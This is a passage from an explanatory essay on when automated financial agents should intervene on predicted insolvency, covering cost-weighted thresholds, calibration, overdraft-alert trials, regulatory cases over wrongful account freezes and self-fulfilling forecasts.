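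Research on corporate bankruptcy dealt with the same trade-off decades earlier. Edward Altman, the economist behind the Z-score, a widely used measure of a company's risk of failure, examined the costs of lending errors in *Commercial Bank Lending* (1980). In 1977, he and two colleagues had built such costs into another bankruptcy model, ZETA. They estimated that a bank loses about 70% of a loan that defaults. Turning away a borrower who would have repaid costs it about 2%, because it can lend or invest the money elsewhere at a slightly lower return. By these estimates, lending to a borrower who defaults is about 35 times as expensive as rejecting one who would have repaid.

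If lending to a firm that fails costs a bank 35 times as much as rejecting a sound one, the bank should refuse any firm with more than a 2.8% chance of failing. Altman and his colleagues also assumed that only about 2% of firms go bankrupt within a year or two, so there are 49 sound firms for every failing one. Because 49 is greater than 35, adjusting the model for both assumptions made it slightly more lenient than the original, which had treated the two groups as equally common and the two errors as equally costly. The adjusted model missed four of 53 bankruptcies, up from two, and wrongly rejected four of 58 sound firms, down from six. With those costs and that base rate, the change reduces the expected cost of errors by about 6%.

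### Probabilities that match events

An action threshold works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and a model can rank accounts well without being well calibrated. Suppose the threshold is 8% and a model predicts a 20% chance of insolvency for accounts whose true chance is 5%. The agent acts on all of them, spending 10 dollars each time and saving 6.50 on average.

Elkan describes this failure in a common type of model, the naive Bayesian classifier, which usually ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. One remedy is to keep the ranking and find by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. Accurate probabilities matter most near the threshold. An agent that acts above 8% makes the same decision whether an account's true chance is 60% or 80%, but it must distinguish 5% from 12%.

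Miscalibration can also come from how developers prepare the training data. When failures are rare, a model built for accuracy can score well by calling every account safe, so developers often discard safe accounts until the two groups are closer in size. To make the model act as though its threshold were 8%, Elkan's formula gives about 11 in every 12 safe accounts to discard. However, he advises against discarding accounts and recommends training on the original data, then applying the threshold to the model's probabilities. If developers discard safe accounts and then treat the model's output as a probability, the agent will intervene far too often.

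The same adjustment is needed when a model moves from one population to another. Elkan proves how to make it, and in terms of odds (the probability of failure divided by the probability of survival) his result is:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

A model whose probabilities are correct in a sample where 34.7% of accounts fail will overstate the risk in a population where 1% fail. If it gives an account 50% in the sample, the correct probability for an identical account in the population is 1.9%. An account in the population would need an unadjusted score of 81% to reach the 8% threshold.

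The adjustment assumes that failing accounts look the same as before and have only become more or less common. A change in the market can break that assumption. If volatility doubled from 40%, a model trained before the change would still predict an 8.5% chance of liquidation for a loan with a health factor of 1.10. The true chance would be 39%, but an agent with a 31% threshold would do nothing. The right threshold also changes in a crash, because fees rise and more payments arrive too late. If the repayment still cost 40 dollars but worked only half the time, the threshold should rise to 53%, and the agent would be right to do nothing at 39%. An operator that updates only the forecast may therefore make the agent's decisions worse.

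Slow changes have a similar effect. In its original sample, the Z-score wrongly classified one of 33 sound manufacturers as bankrupt. By 1999, more than a fifth of the American industrial firms in a large database scored below even the lower of the two cutoffs Altman had considered. The Z-score still flagged most companies that later defaulted, but if no more than 5% of firms failed within a year or two, at least three in four of its warnings were false.

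### Starting and stopping

If an agent starts and stops at the same probability, small movements in the forecast can make it act repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 8%, and each time the forecast reaches 9% the agent repays just enough to bring it down to 7%. If the forecast drifts back up every second day, the agent pays five 10-dollar fees in ten days to guard against a loss of at most 150 dollars. Each repayment looks justified when the agent makes it because the formula does not account for the next one.

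Separate levels for starting and stopping prevent this. The agent might start repaying when the forecast reaches 8% and continue until it falls to 2%, so that only a large change could trigger it again. The fixed rule described earlier has such a gap, since it acts at a health factor of 1.10 and restores the loan to 1.33. Spadea and Seneviratne's agent has no built-in gap. It gets a margin only when its last doubling of the payment happens to exceed the amount needed.

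The harm from a wide gap depends on the intervention. For a repayment, the gap ties up more of the borrower's savings. A freeze is more serious because the account holder goes without the money until the freeze ends. An agent that freezes an account at 60% and releases it only at 20% would keep it frozen at 25%, a probability too low to have justified a freeze. It is better to give ongoing interventions a short time limit and require the agent to justify each extension at the full threshold.

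### High risk and high benefit

In practice, e varies between accounts, and it may be lowest where p is highest. A loan with a 90% chance of liquidation may be minutes from failure and belong to someone with no savings. If the agent can save only one such loan in ten, e is 0.1 and intervening saves 13.50 dollars on average. For a loan with a 30% chance of liquidation and an owner who has money to spare, e might be 0.9 and the average saving 40.50 dollars. If an intervention costs 20 dollars, the agent should act on the second loan and not the first, whereas an agent that ranked loans by risk alone would choose the first.

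The closest field experiment used forecasts of overdrafts. Ben-David, Mintz and Sade (2020), in *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention*, studied users of Mint, a budgeting app with over 20 million users in the United States and Canada. An algorithm calculated each user's chance of a negative balance in the coming week, and the app emailed users whose score passed a threshold. For four months in 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 39,607 users flagged by the algorithm to four groups. A control group of 10,972 received no message. The other groups received Mint's existing message, a shorter one about avoiding fees, or a shorter one about saving money.

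| Message | Change in fees after one week | Change in fees over four months | Average saving over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing message | −5.3% | −3.3% | 9.33 dollars |
| Short, "avoid" | −9.25% | −8.9% | 25.16 dollars |
| Short, "save" | −9.44% | −4.9% | 13.85 dollars |

Even the best message prevented less than a tenth of the fees. Users in the control group paid about eight fees each over the four months, so the algorithm had found people who were very likely to overdraw, and most of them did so despite the warning. But the best message saved about 8 dollars per email, at roughly three emails per user, which easily justifies an alert.

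The reminders worked mainly for users with incomes above the lowest quarter. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that poorer users may avoid bad news, have less attention to spare, or overdraw because they have no cheaper credit, in which case a warning cannot help. The Hebrew University's *Navigating Financial Uncertainty* (2025), a summary of the research, adds that users with higher credit scores were more likely to act on the alerts. This is evidence that people flagged by the same algorithm benefit unequally, but it does not prove that those at highest risk benefit least. Users with higher incomes also paid more fees, so income was a poor measure of risk.

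*Sending out an SMS*, a study by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, allows a more direct comparison by past behaviour. It used the transactions of 1.5 million customers at six banks, two of which had enrolled customers in text alerts automatically. Alerts about unarranged overdrafts cut unarranged overdraft charges by 25%. Customers who had rarely paid these charges avoided as much as half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs.

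A smaller percentage cut can save more money when the bill is larger. In the poorest areas of Britain, the heaviest 1% of users spent an average of 468 dollars on unarranged overdraft charges in 2016, according to Boston College's *Banking on a timely warning*. A 10% cut would save such a customer 47 dollars, whereas halving a yearly bill of 30 dollars would save 15. Boston College, which employs the study's lead researcher, reports that frequent overdrafters and financially vulnerable customers can benefit significantly. An agent therefore has to multiply all three terms rather than rank customers by e alone.

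Later experiments raise doubts about the value of acting early. *Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title and several authors with the earlier article, found that "just-in-time" alerts cut unarranged overdraft and unpaid-item charges by 17% to 19%. Adding early-warning alerts brought no statistically significant further benefit, although the data could not rule out a worthwhile one. An earlier forecast may add little when a customer can cover an overdraft in a minute from another account.

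Research outside credit has compared the two ways of choosing whom to help. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) tested reminders to renew financial aid applications early in an experiment with more than 53,000 college students. In one year, nudging everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. They estimated that nudging half the students, chosen by their preferred method, would achieve about 75% of that gain, compared with 50% for a random half. They also tested targeting by predicted behaviour alone, and note that nobody can know in advance whether to prioritise students with a low, middling or high chance of filing.

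Targeting by benefit is difficult in practice because benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. An operator can check a risk forecast by waiting to see who fails, but nobody can observe the same account both with and without the intervention. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) concludes that choosing people by risk usually does better than choosing at random, and that choosing by benefit does better still when there are enough data to estimate it. Often there are not. Estimating benefit is unusually easy for lending protocols because their liquidation rules are public, so a simulator can estimate how much a given payment would help a given loan, though the borrower's reaction remains unknown.

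### Who should choose the costs

Two people can agree on a forecast and still disagree about whether the agent should act, because a false positive harms them to different degrees. The 2% that Altman and his colleagues assigned to a wrongly refused loan covered the bank's lost return but not the harm to the firm that went without credit. In Elkan's card example, an honest customer's embarrassment at the till counts only because annoying the customer costs the bank 20 dollars. If an operator sets K using only its own losses, the threshold will leave out harm to the account holder unless the operator also faces complaints, loses business or pays compensation as a result.

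The obvious alternative is to let the account holder set the threshold. Only they know whether 1,000 dollars in savings is spare or is next week's rent, and when the same person is harmed by the false positives and benefits from the rescues, how to weigh them seems to be that person's choice. DeFi Saver's customers already choose their own trigger points.

The best evidence against leaving the choice to borrowers comes from pawnshops. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 4,500 customers at six branches of a lender in Mexico City. The standard loan ran for three months with no scheduled payments, and borrowers who defaulted lost both their collateral, usually gold, and anything they had already paid. One group received this loan, a second had to make three monthly payments or be charged a 2% fee on any late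 instalment, and a third could choose between the two contracts. Compulsory payments reduced defaults by 17.5% and borrowers' financial costs by 19%. Only 11% of those given a choice chose the monthly payments, but the trial's estimates imply that those who declined would have saved just as much.

Overconfidence may explain this. Borrowers estimated their chance of repaying at 92% on average, but 44% of the standard loans ended in default. Of those surveyed, 72% said they were completely certain to recover their property, yet 42% of the people in that group who had the standard contract lost it. But certainty did not predict which contract people chose, and DiTraglia and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause. They also caution that lower financial costs do not necessarily make borrowers better off overall.

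If overconfidence is the main cause, these borrowers misjudged p, and the trial gives no reason to think they misjudged K. That would support having the operator supply a tested probability and the account holder decide how much a needless repayment or a frozen card would harm them. A borrower who believes that default is impossible may reject any protection, but can probably still say how much money must stay available for rent. This arrangement would not persuade someone who distrusts the forecast, and it assumes that the operator reports the forecast honestly.

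The operator may have a financial reason not to protect customers. In the standard Mexican pawn contract, the lender earns 43% of the loan when a borrower defaults and 22.5% when the borrower repays on the last day. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that compulsory payments cut profits by 12% to 19% per borrower, and no other pawnshop in the city offered them. Overdraft alerts also reduce what banks earn from charges, by an estimated £170 million to £240 million a year across the British market. Such an operator can discourage protection by entering a high value for K, without altering the forecast.

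Regulators have already made this choice for overdraft alerts. For years most British banks offered alerts to customers who signed up, but only 3% to 8% did. The Competition and Markets Authority then required banks to enrol customers automatically, and the FCA later extended the requirement to more banks and more kinds of overdraft. Adams and colleagues found broad support for automatic enrolment, even among customers who had opted out. A single rule works here because an alert does so little harm to anyone. A freeze may be harmless to someone with a second account but disastrous to someone without one, so any single threshold would be wrong for many people. A regulator could more sensibly set a minimum K, to stop operators from treating a freeze as nearly harmless, and let account holders choose a higher one.

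Some would reject the whole calculation because they think certain harms should not be traded against money. If an agent freezes a family's account and the family cannot buy medicine, the formula treats that harm as a number, which enough 150-dollar savings elsewhere will outweigh. Those savings also go to other people, so the family cannot regard the harm as something it bears for its own protection.

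A defender of the formula can reply that costs need not be sums of money, since Elkan allows them to represent wasted time or the severity of an illness. But the harms still end up on one scale. A stronger reply is that every agent that sometimes freezes accounts has an implicit price for the harm of a freeze. If it freezes at a 50% forecast to prevent a 150-dollar loss, and freezes work 87% of the time, its threshold implies that this harm is worth 65 dollars or less. If the design leaves out K, the agent still acts on such a price, but nobody has examined it.

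The reply shows that such prices exist, but not that every harm should have one. An operator can forbid an agent to freeze an account that receives wages or pays for medicine, whatever the forecast, and use the formula for everything else. Supporters of such a ban accept that it will sometimes allow a loss that a freeze would have prevented.

Whom to help first is also a moral question. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* found that choosing people by how much they would benefit gave better results than choosing them by risk, even when the measure of welfare gave extra weight to high-risk people, unless that weight was extremely large. Yet *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong ethical reasons to put those at greatest risk first, and that doing so may fit common ideas of who deserves help. This argument has some force for an alert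 or an offer of advice, since little is lost by helping people who will probably fail anyway. It is much weaker for a forced sale, which takes something from the people it is meant to help and leaves them with less if it fails.

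## What a mistaken intervention costs, and who pays

The action threshold rises with the cost of an intervention, which was 10, 40 or 200 dollars in the examples so far. Acting on a correct forecast can prevent a loss larger than that cost, but when the forecast is wrong, the account holder pays and gets nothing in return. The best evidence of how large the cost can be comes from three American enforcement cases, two against banks that froze accounts and one against a savings app that overdrew customers' accounts.

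### The costs of a false positive

Account holders still own money that an agent freezes or moves, but they can't use it, and the cost to them depends on whether they have to borrow in the meantime and at what rate. Someone who would have earned 5% a year on 1,050 dollars loses 2 dollars if an agent ties the money up for two weeks. Someone who has to borrow the same amount from a payday lender, at a typical American price of 15 dollars per 100, pays 158 dollars. Long freezes are expensive even for a business with better credit. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that a precious-metals dealer in San Diego is suing Bank of America over about 50,000 dollars that he says he has been unable to access for 18 months. Borrowing that sum for as long at 10% interest would cost 7,500 dollars.

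Freezing an account also stops payments. If the rent is late, the landlord may charge a fee, and unfreezing the account does not cancel that fee. A forced sale can have other costs. If an agent sells 3,000 dollars of ether and the price then rises by 10%, the account holder needs 3,300 dollars to buy it back. The sale may also trigger tax. If the ether cost 1,000 dollars and the tax rate on gains is 20%, the bill is 400 dollars. Part of that tax is paid early rather than added, because a holder who buys the ether back will usually owe less tax on a later sale.

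Correcting a mistake takes time, even where the law gives customers a right to contest it. Ten hours on the phone, at 15 dollars an hour, cost 150 dollars. The simplest remedy is for the operator to return the money and refund its own charges, but that repairs only some of the harm:

| Cost | Does returning the money repair it? | What else repair would take |
|---|---|---|
| Money out of reach | Partly | Interest, or the price of a replacement loan |
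| Late fees owed to others | No | Payment of each fee |
| Assets sold at a bad price | No | The same assets, or the rise in price since the sale |
| Tax on a forced sale | No | Payment of the extra tax |
| Time spent on an appeal | No | Payment for the hours |
| Distress | No | Compensation, at a figure someone has to choose |
| Loss of a home or a business | No | Often nothing is enough |

### Frozen accounts at two banks

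The largest case is in the *Consent Order* (2022) that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued against Wells Fargo. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank relied largely on an automated system to find accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit. The bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, although only one deposit was in doubt. The freezes affected more than a million customers. On average, they had no access to their money for at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance.

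In a press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" for these freezes, but according to the order, the system passed suspect accounts to employees for review.

Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 states. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank describes how it handled cardholders' reports that someone else had taken money from their cards. Until September 2020, the bank's investigation could include checking where the transaction took place, looking at cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder. After a surge in reports, the bank introduced a filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank automatically rejected the claim and, for most of the following months, froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their benefits, and a frozen account accepted no new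 payments.

These freezes lasted weeks or sometimes months. Some cardholders ran up late fees and interest or missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars. In California, the bank generally told people to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 was resolving only 1% of the calls it received. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media, so the harm from the same mistake depended partly on whether the customer could find someone influential to complain for them.

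In March 2021 the bank kept the filter but replaced freezes with blocks, which it lifted once customers had proved their identity directly to the bank. This made it easier for customers to correct the filter's mistakes. An operator can therefore reduce the harm from false positives without improving its forecasts.

Both banks were predicting fraud, not insolvency. A bank that warns a suspected fraudster may never recover the money, so it has a reason to freeze the account before explaining why. An agent that expects a customer to miss a payment usually has no such reason and can ask the customer first. But losing access to money does the same harm whatever the reason for the freeze, and people close to insolvency have little else to live on. Bank of America's unemployed cardholders probably resemble them more than the average Wells Fargo customer does.

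### A savings algorithm that overdrew accounts

Hello Digit, a financial technology company, predicted whether its customers could spare money. For $5 a month, its algorithm analysed a customer's checking account, decided how much to save and when, and transferred the money without asking each time. The company advertised that it never transferred more than a customer could afford, but the CFPB found that its transfers routinely caused overdrafts. *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (Goodman and Tilley, 2022) summarises the regulator's allegations that the algorithm sometimes used stale or inaccurate data and that 1–2% of users incurred overdrafts as a result.

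The error rate was only 1–2%, but the harm was not spread evenly. Customers could move their savings back, but their bank had already charged the overdraft fee. Digit had promised to reimburse these fees, and it received nearly 70,000 requests from 2017 onwards. According to *Algorithmic Action*, an article by the credit union trade association NAFCU, Digit reimbursed each user for no more than two overdrafts and refused users who had cancelled their subscription or disconnected their bank account because of an overdraft. The limit of two remained until at least mid-2020, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022). Customers whose accounts the algorithm overdrew more than twice therefore had to pay the later fees themselves.

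### What the compensation covered

All three companies settled without admitting the regulator's findings about their conduct. For the freezes, Wells Fargo had to pay at least $150 to each affected customer or group of joint owners. It was paying over $160 million to more than a million people, so the average was probably close to that minimum. A $150 payment may be generous to someone with a second account elsewhere, but it would not cover the $158 cost of the payday loan in the earlier example.

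The same order is much more detailed about wrongful car repossessions, and its list of payments is a useful guide to the cost of any mistaken forced sale. Wells Fargo had to pay each affected customer 1,500 dollars for transport and 2,500 dollars for other expenses, and refund any repossession costs the customer had paid. If it had sold the car for less than its market value, it had to pay the difference. It also had to cover any extra tax caused by reporting too much of the customer's debt as forgiven. In at least 38,000 other cases, the bank had taken too long to sell a repossessed car, and it paid more than 40 million dollars for the lost value, or about 1,050 dollars per car.

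An order required Bank of America to repay the claims it had wrongly rejected and add a lump sum for financial harm caused by the time an account stayed frozen or blocked. The bank also had to let customers who could document larger losses ask an independent administrator for more. A lump sum reaches people who would never apply, but it pays too little to someone who lost a home. An individual review can correct this, though it takes more of that person's time.

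Neither bank order set a payment for distress, but some tribunals do award one. The State Bank of India froze 9,000 rupees in a police officer's salary account in September 2025 and could not justify the freeze to a consumer commission. The officer died while the case was pending. The Indian Express' *SBI ordered to pay Rs 40,000 after freezing Rs 9,000* (2026) reports that the commission awarded 30,000 rupees for distress and 10,000 for legal costs.

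Hello Digit had to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose reimbursement requests it had refused, and a penalty of $2.7 million, about 40 times as much. At $35 per overdraft fee, $68,145 would cover fewer than 2,000 fees. The penalty may deter other companies, but it does not go directly to the people whose accounts the algorithm overdrew.

Some of these orders have ended. In January, Wells Fargo (2025) announced the termination of its order, nearly 11 months before its latest possible expiry date. In September, the CFPB (2025) ended an order against U.S. Bank over the bank's unemployment benefit cards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, terminated its parallel order against Bank of America in 2026, according to *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026).

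The CFPB's own order against Bank of America was due to last until at least July 2027, and its order against Hello Digit until August 2027. Both may still be in force. The docket in the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* lists no termination, and the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* mentions none. The lack of a mention is weak evidence that the Bank of America order continues, because the CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* doesn't mention the end of the Wells Fargo order either.

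### The least restrictive measure

The Wells Fargo order also required the bank, when it suspected a fraudulent deposit, to hold only that deposit or use another restraint short of a full freeze, if this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. This is the principle of the least restrictive measure, under which the operator should choose the intervention that prevents the loss while interfering least with the account holder. If 500 dollars in a 3,000-dollar account are in doubt, holding only the doubtful deposit leaves the customer 2,500 dollars to live on.

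The Bank of America order instead barred the bank from freezing a benefit account solely because of an automated filter. Once the bank had another reason, this rule did not stop it from freezing the whole account. The Wells Fargo rule limited how much of an account could be frozen, so it would have protected customers even when the suspicion was well founded.

An agent that predicts insolvency can follow the same principle. If it predicts that a customer will run out of money before the rent is due, it can suggest postponing one large purchase and leave the account open. With a loan, it can repay enough to restore a safe margin without closing the position.

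The principle is harder to apply when the milder measure is less effective. Suppose there is a 50% chance of losing 500 dollars. A freeze costs the customer 150 dollars and prevents 95% of such losses, while a hold costs 10 dollars and prevents 80%. After costs, the hold saves an average of 190 dollars and the freeze 87.50, so the hold is better, even though an operator could argue that it is not sufficient and that the principle therefore permits the freeze. If 5,000 dollars were at stake, the freeze would be better, saving an average of 2,225 dollars against 1,990 for the hold. An operator therefore has to compare costs as well as ask whether the milder measure is sufficient.

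It also matters who judges whether a freeze is justified. The Wells Fargo order still allowed the bank to block all withdrawals when this was "reasonable and appropriate" to protect itself, payment systems or its customers from fraud. A bank that wanted to freeze accounts frequently could try to rely on that exception, and its customers would rarely have the information to challenge it.

### Losses when nobody acts

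An operator that never intervened would avoid all false positives, but its customers would suffer losses it could have prevented. According to a retrospective by Gauntlet, which models risk for lending protocols, 18 Aave borrowers lost collateral this way in May 2021 when their top-ups failed on a congested network.

An agent that reacted at the same moment would have faced the same congestion. To save those loans, it would have had to act earlier, when liquidation was less certain, and it would then have acted on more loans that were never going to fail. In a calm market, the weekly risk at a health factor of 1.10 was 8.5%, so an agent that repaid every time a loan fell to that level would act needlessly in more than nine cases out of ten, judged over the following week. That may still be worthwhile if each repayment is cheap.

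The Wells Fargo order also covers borrowers who should have been offered help but were not. Lenders can modify a mortgage to make it easier for a borrower in difficulty to keep paying. From at least 2011 to April 2018, an error in the bank's formulas overstated legal fees, so the bank sometimes failed to offer a modification to borrowers who qualified. Some of these borrowers lost their homes. The bank noticed the problem in 2013, wrongly concluded that it did no harm, and attempted a correction that did not work. The bank was paying about 77.2 million dollars for roughly 3,200 mortgage accounts, an average of about 24,000 dollars each, or about 160 times the minimum payment for a frozen account.

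The two payments cover different kinds of harm, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But if a missed intervention costs a family 24,000 dollars, an offer that takes an hour of their time is justified even when the chance of default is very small. The same small chance may not justify a freeze, because a freeze can itself make a family miss its mortgage payment.

Tribunals have also ordered banks to pay for acting too slowly. A man in India lost 202,000 rupees to fraud in 2023 and reported it within a day, but only 62,131 rupees remained in the fraudster's account to be frozen. The Indian Express' *Man loses Rs 1.39 lakh in cyber fraud* (2026) reports that a consumer commission held two banks responsible, including the State Bank of India. They had to repay the missing sum of about 139,000 rupees, plus 25,000 in compensation and 10,000 in costs. The compensation was close to the 30,000 rupees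 that the police officer's family received for the opposite mistake. The total was much higher because the banks also had to replace the stolen money, while the officer's money was still in the bank.

### Do operators intervene too often?

Operators may have a reason to intervene too often if they bear most of the loss from failing to act and account holders bear most of the harm from mistaken interventions. An operator that sets the threshold to suit itself would then set it lower than is best for everyone taken together.

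The break-even formula can make this more exact. An operator that considers only its own money will divide its share of the cost of intervening by its share of the loss it expects to prevent. Its threshold is too low when

operator's share of the cost of intervening < operator's share of the loss

Suppose a freeze costs 150 dollars in total and prevents 90% of a 1,000-dollar loss. Counting everyone's costs, the operator should freeze when the chance of insolvency exceeds 17%. If the operator bears 10 dollars of the cost and 900 dollars of the loss, it will act above 1.2%. If it bears 10 dollars of the cost and 50 dollars of the loss, it will wait until the chance exceeds 22%, which is too late. An operator that bears little of the loss may therefore intervene too rarely, as might a pawnshop that profits from defaults.

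Some evidence supports the first premise, that operators bear the losses from the cases they miss. *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious Transactions* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the brokerage 7.5 million dollars because a risk-score threshold had kept possibly suspicious transactions from reaching human investigators. A firm that fears such a fine can lower its threshold and accept more false alarms. Bank of America had promised cardholders that they would not be liable for unauthorised transactions they reported within a reasonable time, so each claim it rejected saved it money.

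A staff shortage may also explain the bank's behaviour. An internal presentation in September 2020 described detailed reviews of individual accounts as unmanageable at that volume. But a shortage does not explain why, rather than paying doubtful claims and absorbing the fraud, the bank rejected them and froze the accounts, as we would expect from the incentive argument.

False positives harm account holders, but they can also cost the bank money. Bank of America paid 225 million dollars in penalties to the CFPB and the OCC, or at most 2,250 dollars for each of the more than 100,000 cardholders whose reports matched the filter. The total was far more than Merrill Lynch's fine for missing suspicious transactions. But the penalties came almost two years after the bank began using the filter, and an operator that doubts it will ever be penalized has little reason to allow for penalties.

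The argument should not hold where the account holder pays for the agent and can dismiss it, but Hello Digit shows that these conditions are not always enough. Its customers paid a flat fee, but the company also kept a significant part of the interest on their savings, so it earned more when it transferred more. To judge whether an agent is likely to overreact, an account holder should therefore ask whether its operator earns more when the agent intervenes.

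Full refunds would also weaken the argument, because they would shift the cost of mistakes back to the operator. They would have to cover late fees, lost time and other losses that returning the money does not repair. Digit's refunds covered only overdraft fees, and only twice. Refunds can also make an operator too cautious. If it pays for every mistaken freeze but loses nothing when a customer becomes insolvent, it would hardly ever act.

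Competition helps only if customers can compare operators and leave. Bank of America's cardholders could not choose another bank for their benefit cards because the states had awarded the contracts, although Californians could ask for cheques by post. Customers of ordinary banks have more choice, but they rarely know how often a bank freezes accounts by mistake, and they cannot move their money once a freeze begins. Advertising fewer freezes might also attract fraudsters, which would make banks reluctant to compete this way.

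The enforcement cases do not show whether operators intervene too often, because regulators chose them for the harm they involved. The Wells Fargo order does not give the number of frozen accounts that had received fraudulent deposits. The Bank of America order lists about 188,000 reports from cardholders whom the filter had wrongly refused, but does not give the number of correct refusals. Consultants Hunt-Fuhr, Marker and Tran observe in *What we can learn from the CFPB’s record $3.7 billion judgment* that all fraud rules produce some false positives and that the CFPB has never stated how many would make a filter faulty.

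Better evidence would come from accounts just above an operator's threshold. In the example, if the operator weighed everyone's costs, about 17% of these accounts would lead to a loss without a freeze. If the true rate were 2%, the operator would be freezing too many accounts. It could measure the rate by leaving a random sample of these accounts near the threshold open and recording the losses. At a 2% loss rate, testing 1,000 accounts would cost about 20,000 dollars, so an operator might prefer to cap the amount at risk in each one.

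A change in one country's law could test the incentive argument. If the argument is right, banks newly required to reimburse more of their customers' fraud losses should freeze more innocent customers' accounts than similar banks in other countries. The increase should be smaller at banks that already compensated customers for mistaken freezes. If freezes rose equally at all banks, or only where fraud had also risen, the cause would probably be something other than how losses are divided.

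## When the intervention changes the outcome

An intervention can prevent an insolvency, waste money on a sound account, or cause the insolvency that the agent predicted. A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if acting on it makes it less likely. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, credit a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others with the term performative prediction, which covers both. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem much further back, to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself.

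### A credit line and a timely repayment

Suppose a lender has given 100 similar firms a $20,000 credit line each. If the lines stay open, 10 firms will default. If the lender cuts them, 60 will default, because they can't pay wages while they wait for customers to pay. The lender earns $3,000 on each open line, and cutting a line reduces what a defaulting firm owes from $20,000 to $5,000. It therefore cuts any line with a predicted risk above 20%, where the expected saving exceeds the lost income.

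Now suppose that a faulty model gives every firm a 60% chance of default. The lender cuts all the lines, 60 firms default, and the model looks perfect, although the cuts caused 50 of the defaults. The lender loses an average of 3,000 dollars per firm. If it had left the lines open, it would have earned 3,000 dollars per firm and lost 2,000, for a net gain of 1,000. The lender wrongly assumed that the risk would be the same whether or not it cut the lines. With a forecast of 10%, it would have kept them open, and that forecast would also have come true.

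A timely repayment has the opposite effect. Suppose that 100 loans each have a 40% chance of liquidation, and an agent makes repayments on all of them, preventing 87% of the liquidations that would otherwise occur. About five loans are liquidated instead of 40. Someone who compared the forecast with the result would conclude that the model had overstated the risk eightfold, although it was right about what would have happened without the repayments.

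In this second example, no forecast can match the result. If the agent acts on forecasts above 8%, a forecast of 40% leads to a failure rate of about 5%, while a forecast of 5% leads to no action and a failure rate of 40%. Morgenstern's critics showed that a matching forecast exists if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, but an action threshold makes outcomes change abruptly.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate forecasts are always possible, however strongly they affect the outcome, but adds that they are often undesirable. In the example, a forecaster could predict a failure risk just above 8% for 92 of the loans and just below 8% for the other eight. The agent would protect the 92, and about eight loans in all would fail. The forecasts would be accurate on average, but only because the forecaster had left eight endangered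 borrowers without help. An agent should instead forecast what will happen if it does nothing, and separately estimate what its action would change.

### Frontier Airlines

Frontier Airlines' bankruptcy in April 2008 may be a real case of a self-fulfilling forecast, though people, not software, made the decision. Airlines sell tickets long before the flight, and if an airline stops flying, its card processor may have to refund the passengers. According to CU Times' *Frontier Blames Credit Card Processor for Chapter 11* (2008), processors normally pass on ticket revenue within a couple of days, but they can hold back part of a financially weak airline's revenue until its passengers have flown.

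The Green Sheet's *Agreement keeps Frontier flying* (2008) reports that First Data, Frontier's main processor, planned to raise this holdback from 45% to 100% as of May. On a 200-dollar ticket, Frontier would have received nothing until the flight, instead of 110 dollars within days. According to a Frontier executive's statement filed with the bankruptcy petition, cited in Digital Transactions' *Bankrupt Frontier Airlines Claims First Data Tried To Clip Its Wings*, First Data gave notice on a Tuesday that it would start increasing its reserve by 75.5 million dollars that Friday, 11 April. Frontier filed for bankruptcy on 10 April, which blocked the increase.

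Frontier's chief executive, Sean Menke, said the airline had enough cash for its operating needs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Airline pushed into bankruptcy by worried credit card processor*. First Data, the processor, did not accept that it had caused the bankruptcy filing and said it regretted that "current economic conditions" had led to it. Solman (2008), in *What Triggered Frontier Airline's Bankruptcy Filing*, suggested that First Data had seen fuel costs soar, demand fall and similar airlines fail, although he admitted that he knew little about the case. Waiting was risky for First Data because each new ticket added to the refunds it might owe.

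The notice clearly affected when Frontier filed, since the airline went to court before First Data had withheld any of the extra money. It is unknown whether Frontier would have failed later anyway. Menke's claim about cash came from a company that was threatening to sue, and a processor had reason to worry about an airline in that market. The two companies later agreed to continue card processing on a "business as usual" basis with protection for First Data, according to insideARM's *Frontier Airlines and First Data Announce*. The agreement suggests a milder measure could have worked, but by then Frontier was under court protection and First Data's position had changed.

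### Why depositors run

When many people act on the same forecast, each can make a sensible decision and all of them can end up worse off. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explain how this happens at a bank that has no bad loans. The bank invests its deposits in projects that pay well if they run to completion but only return the original sum if it stops them early. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. The bank promises a fixed payment to anyone who withdraws early, and the others share whatever remains at the end:

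payment for waiting = R × (1 − r × f) ÷ (1 − f)

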